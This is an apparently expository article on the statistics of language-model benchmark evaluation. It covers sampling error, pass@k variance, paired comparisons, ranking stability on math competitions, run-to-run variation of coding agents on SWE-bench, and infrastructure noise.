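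Problems that the model always or never solves add no sampling error, but the score still depends on which problems are in the benchmark. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models answering 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. If each model's answers never change, the second will lead by two on every run. But with 100 new questions from the same source, a model's score would typically change by about 5, so a lead of two is weak evidence of which model is better in general.

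Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, combines the two sources in one formula. With M problems and n samples of each, the variance of the mean score is

(variance of p across problems + average of p(1 − p)/n) / M.

If success probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/(6n). For 100 problems, this gives:

| Samples per problem | Standard error for these 100 problems | Standard error for all problems of this kind |
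|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 2.9 points | 4.1 points |
| 5 | 1.8 points | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 0.4 points | 2.9 points |

The middle column indicates whether a rerun of the same benchmark would give the same score. The last column applies to claims about general ability. Its values barely fall after five or ten samples, and only adding problems can lower them much further.

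A common mistake is to treat every sample as a separate problem. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 problems with 20 samples each. Treating the 400 samples as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct value for the wider set of problems was 7.3.

Treating similar problems as independent also makes the standard error too small. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was three times as large once the calculation accounted for the shared passages. Turbulence's 6,000 questions come from only 60 templates, so they too provide much less independent evidence than 6,000 unrelated questions would.

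### Comparing models on the same problems

Two models usually find many of the same problems hard, so a hard set of problems lowers both scores and affects the difference between them less. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by computing the difference on each problem first and then averaging. Wang estimates how large a difference between two models on HumanEval must be to reach significance at the usual 5% level, when the models score around 50%:

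| Method | One sample per problem | Average of many samples |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and repeated sampling work best together, because pairing reduces the error from the choice of problems and repeated sampling reduces the rest. Across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that sampling was typically the larger source of error in paired comparisons, so averaging over several samples usually helps a lot.

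Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for more samples. Miller considers a true-or-false test on which a model's success probabilities at temperature 1 are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, the model always gives its preferred answer, so each probability becomes 0 or 1. The sampling error disappears, but the variance across problems triples from 1/12 to 1/4. With 100 questions, the standard error is then 5 points, however many samples the evaluator draws.

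### Why pass@k is noisiest when k is close to n

When k equals n, the number of samples per problem, the samples form only one group of k. The problem's estimated pass@k is then 1 if any sample succeeded and 0 otherwise, so one lucky sample can change it from 0 to 1. With more samples, the estimator averages over many groups and can take values in between.

Milletarì and Kundu derive an exact formula for the resulting variance. For 100 problems that a model solves with probability 0.1 each, the true mean is 10% and the true pass@10 is 65%. The standard errors are:

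| Samples per problem | Mean correctness | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 points | 4.8 points |
| 20 | 0.7 points | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 0.3 points | 1.2 points |

Going from 10 to 20 samples cuts the error of pass@10 by 39% and the error of the mean by 29%. This supports the rule in *QuestA* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, that the number of samples should be at least twice k. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) uses 32 samples for k up to 16 with one model and 128 samples for k up to 32 with another. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) also uses 128 samples in its most thorough evaluations.

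Pass@k can magnify the differences between models, so a larger standard error does not necessarily make it worse for ranking. If a second model solves each problem with probability 0.12, it leads by 2 points on the mean and by 7 points on pass@10. With ten samples per problem, these leads are 2.1 and 1.5 times the standard errors in the table. With 100 samples, they are 6.7 and 5.9 times the standard errors. The mean separates the models better in both cases, but its advantage is smaller than the standard errors alone suggest.

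### Ranking 11 models with 80 samples per problem

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, measured how quickly rankings settle. They tested 11 models on four mathematics competitions of only 30 problems each (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and BrUMO 2025), with 80 samples per problem.

Their reference was the ranking by mean correctness over all 80 samples. They then resampled the results 100,000 times and recorded how many samples per problem it took for each metric's ranking to match the reference and stay the same. On two benchmarks, the averages were:

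| Benchmark | Ranking by the mean | Ranking by pass@k (best of k = 2, 4 and 8) |
|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 | 44.2 | 69.5 |
| BrUMO 2025 | 27.1 | 48.5 |

On AIME 2024, the pass@k rankings often failed to match the reference ranking within 80 samples. On AIME 2025, even the ranking by the mean did not reliably stabilize.

A single swapped pair of models prevents an exact match, so the researchers also used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair. Rankings by the mean reached a τ above 0.90 with ten samples per problem on all four benchmarks. For 11 models without ties, that means at most two of the 55 pairs were in the wrong order.

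The closest pair of models largely determines how many samples an exact ranking needs. Hariri and colleagues simulated two models with true means of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 problems. After 80 samples per problem, the better model ranked first only 83.7% of the time, and it took about 199 samples per problem to reach 95%. Halving the gap would require about four times as many samples. Adding models tends to create more close pairs, and with 20 models the rankings did not stabilize on any of the four benchmarks.

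### The Bayesian estimate and its intervals

Hariri and colleagues recommend replacing both pass@k and the plain average with a Bayesian estimate. This starts from a prior, a statement of how likely each success probability is before testing, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, which treats all success probabilities as equally likely, the estimate for a problem with c correct samples out of n is

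(c + 1)/(n + 2).

The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every problem, so two successes in five samples give 3/7, or 0.43, instead of 0.40. If all models have the same number of samples, averaging these values over problems ranks the models in the same order as the plain means. The ranking in the table therefore settles faster because it uses the mean, not because of the Bayesian method.

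The Bayesian method's advantage is that it measures uncertainty better. Milletarì and Kundu warn that putting c/n into the usual standard error formula gives zero for a problem with no successes, even though the next sample might succeed. After no successes in five samples, the Bayesian estimate is 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.12.

Hariri and colleagues advise against naming a winner when two models' intervals overlap, but they use a more lenient rule in their own rankings. They divide the difference between two neighbouring models' scores by the standard deviation of that difference, and give the models the same rank if the result is below 1.645, which corresponds to 95% confidence in the order. If both scores have the same standard deviation σ, the models need a gap of 2.3σ to receive different ranks, while their 95% intervals stop overlapping only at 3.9σ. Under the lenient rule,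 the 20 models received 11 distinct ranks on AIME 2025 and 13 or 14 on each of the other benchmarks.

These intervals cover only the sampling error on the 30 problems in each benchmark, so they do not show whether the same model would lead on next year's competition.

### Whether the comparison is fair to pass@k

The reference ranking favours the mean because it ranks models by their mean over 80 samples, so the mean matches it by definition at 80 samples. Pass@k may rank the models differently even with unlimited samples, because two models' order can reverse as k grows. If pass@k fails to match the reference within 80 samples, the cause could be noise, a real difference in what the metrics measure, or both.

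The researchers' simulation is a fairer test. It used 11 artificial models with known success probabilities, which all the metrics eventually ranked in the same order. The mean still reached that ranking faster, which is good evidence that it needs fewer samples when the metrics agree on the true order. This doesn't justify using the mean to measure what a model can do in eight attempts.

In a follow-up, *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) compared 72 ranking methods on 20 models and the same four competitions. They measured each method's agreement with the ranking by the mean over 80 samples and, separately, its stability, meaning its agreement with its own ranking from all 80. They note that different methods may not approach the same order, however many samples they use.

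With all 80 samples, between 19 and 34 of the other methods gave exactly the same order as the mean, depending on the benchmark. On HMMT 2025, the hardest benchmark, pass@2 had a τ of 0.937 with the mean, so the two metrics ordered about six of the 190 pairs of models differently. Both rankings used the same 80 samples, so the difference comes from how the metrics weight the problems, though the models in some of these pairs may be too close to rank reliably.

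With one sample per problem, the best methods' rankings had a τ of 0.78 to 0.86 with the reference ranking, so about 7–11% of pairs were in the wrong order. Pass@2 and higher need at least two samples, so the follow-up's one-sample test does not measure their stability.

The most stable method was less accurate than the mean. When the researchers pooled the four competitions, a voting rule called Nanson's method agreed best with its own final ranking (0.892), but its agreement with the mean's final ranking was 0.807. Ranking by the mean of one sample per problem scored 0.865 against the mean's final ranking.

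The follow-up also tested adding each model's greedy answer to the data as a low-compute way to steady a ranking from one sample. This made the rankings vary less, but on the pooled benchmarks it lowered agreement with the reference from 0.865 to 0.786. Some models do relatively better with greedy decoding than with random sampling, so the extra answers shifted the ranking towards a different order.

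### How much coding agents vary between runs

Agent benchmarks have more problems than these competitions, but each sample costs far more. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of 12 configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, combining three models, two sets of agent software and two temperature settings. A configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored between 21.4% and 26.4% with the same software and settings.

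Temperature 0 did not remove the variation. In two runs at that setting, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens about a bug in Django, a web framework. One run then searched a single file and ended with a broken patch, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

The standard deviation between full runs of the benchmark ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. From this, the researchers calculated how many runs each of two agents needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level:

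| True difference | Least variable agents (0.7) | Typical agents (1.5) | Most variable agents (1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Detecting a one-point difference between typical agents would therefore take 18,000 single-problem runs per agent, and the result would hold only for these 500 problems.

A few overall scores give a poor estimate of how much an agent's score varies between runs. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of an early GPT-4 agent on SWE-bench Lite, with scores between 17.33% and 18.67% and a standard deviation of 0.49 points. Its pass@2 was 23.89%, about 6 points above its pass@1 of 17.94%. That gap equals the average of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of solving a given problem, and implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points in the overall score on the benchmark's 300 problems. With that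 standard deviation, six independent runs would have scores this close together only about 2% of the time.

Wang recommends estimating sampling error from the results on individual problems. In a simulation with 100 problems and five runs, this estimate had about 1/500 the variance of one based on the five overall scores.

### Errors that more samples do not remove

The computer that runs an agent can also change its score. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, at six levels of computing resources. At the strictest level, the system shut down a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory. Removing the limits raised the success rate by 6 percentage points.

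Raising the resource limit to three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate did not change significantly, because most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely reduced infrastructure failures by another 1.6 percentage points and raised the success rate by almost 4 points. Without a limit, the agent could use approaches that need more memory, such as installing large software packages.

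The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic tested 227 problems with ten samples each, and five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Scores rose steadily with memory, but the exact size of the gain is uncertain because its sampling error could be as large as 1.5 points.

Repeating the benchmark on the same computers would not remove this kind of error, because every run has the same limits. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. It has also seen success rates change with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy. It has not measured this effect but suggests spreading runs over several days.

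According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure difficulties. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

### How many runs laboratories average

Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to Digital Applied (2026), the card's scores are averages over five trials unless otherwise stated. Competitors' figures come from their own reports, so the computing setups may differ.

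Agentpedia lists these SWE-bench Verified scores from the card: 95.5% for Mythos 5, 95.0% for Fable 5 and 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. At a score of 95%, five trials of 500 problems give a sampling error of at most about 0.4 points. The half-point gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between either of them and Opus 4.8 is far too large for chance to explain.

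Scores further from 100% tend to vary more. By Bjarnason and colleagues' method, running each of two typical agents five times gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.7 points between them. Five runs are clearly better than one, but they are too few to support a ranking based on one-point leads.

Some evaluators publish margins of error with their scores. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) includes these results from APEX-Agents, a separate benchmark of tasks in law, banking and consulting:

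| Model | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.6% ± 3.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 45.0% ± 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.5% ± 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.4% ± 3.9 |

If these are 95% margins, neither of Hariri and colleagues' rules separates Gemini from Fable 5. Only one rule separates Gemini from Opus 4.8, because their intervals overlap slightly but the difference is about 2.5 times its standard error. Both rules rank Gemini above GPT-5.5. A paired comparison of results on each task could probably settle more of the order without new runs.
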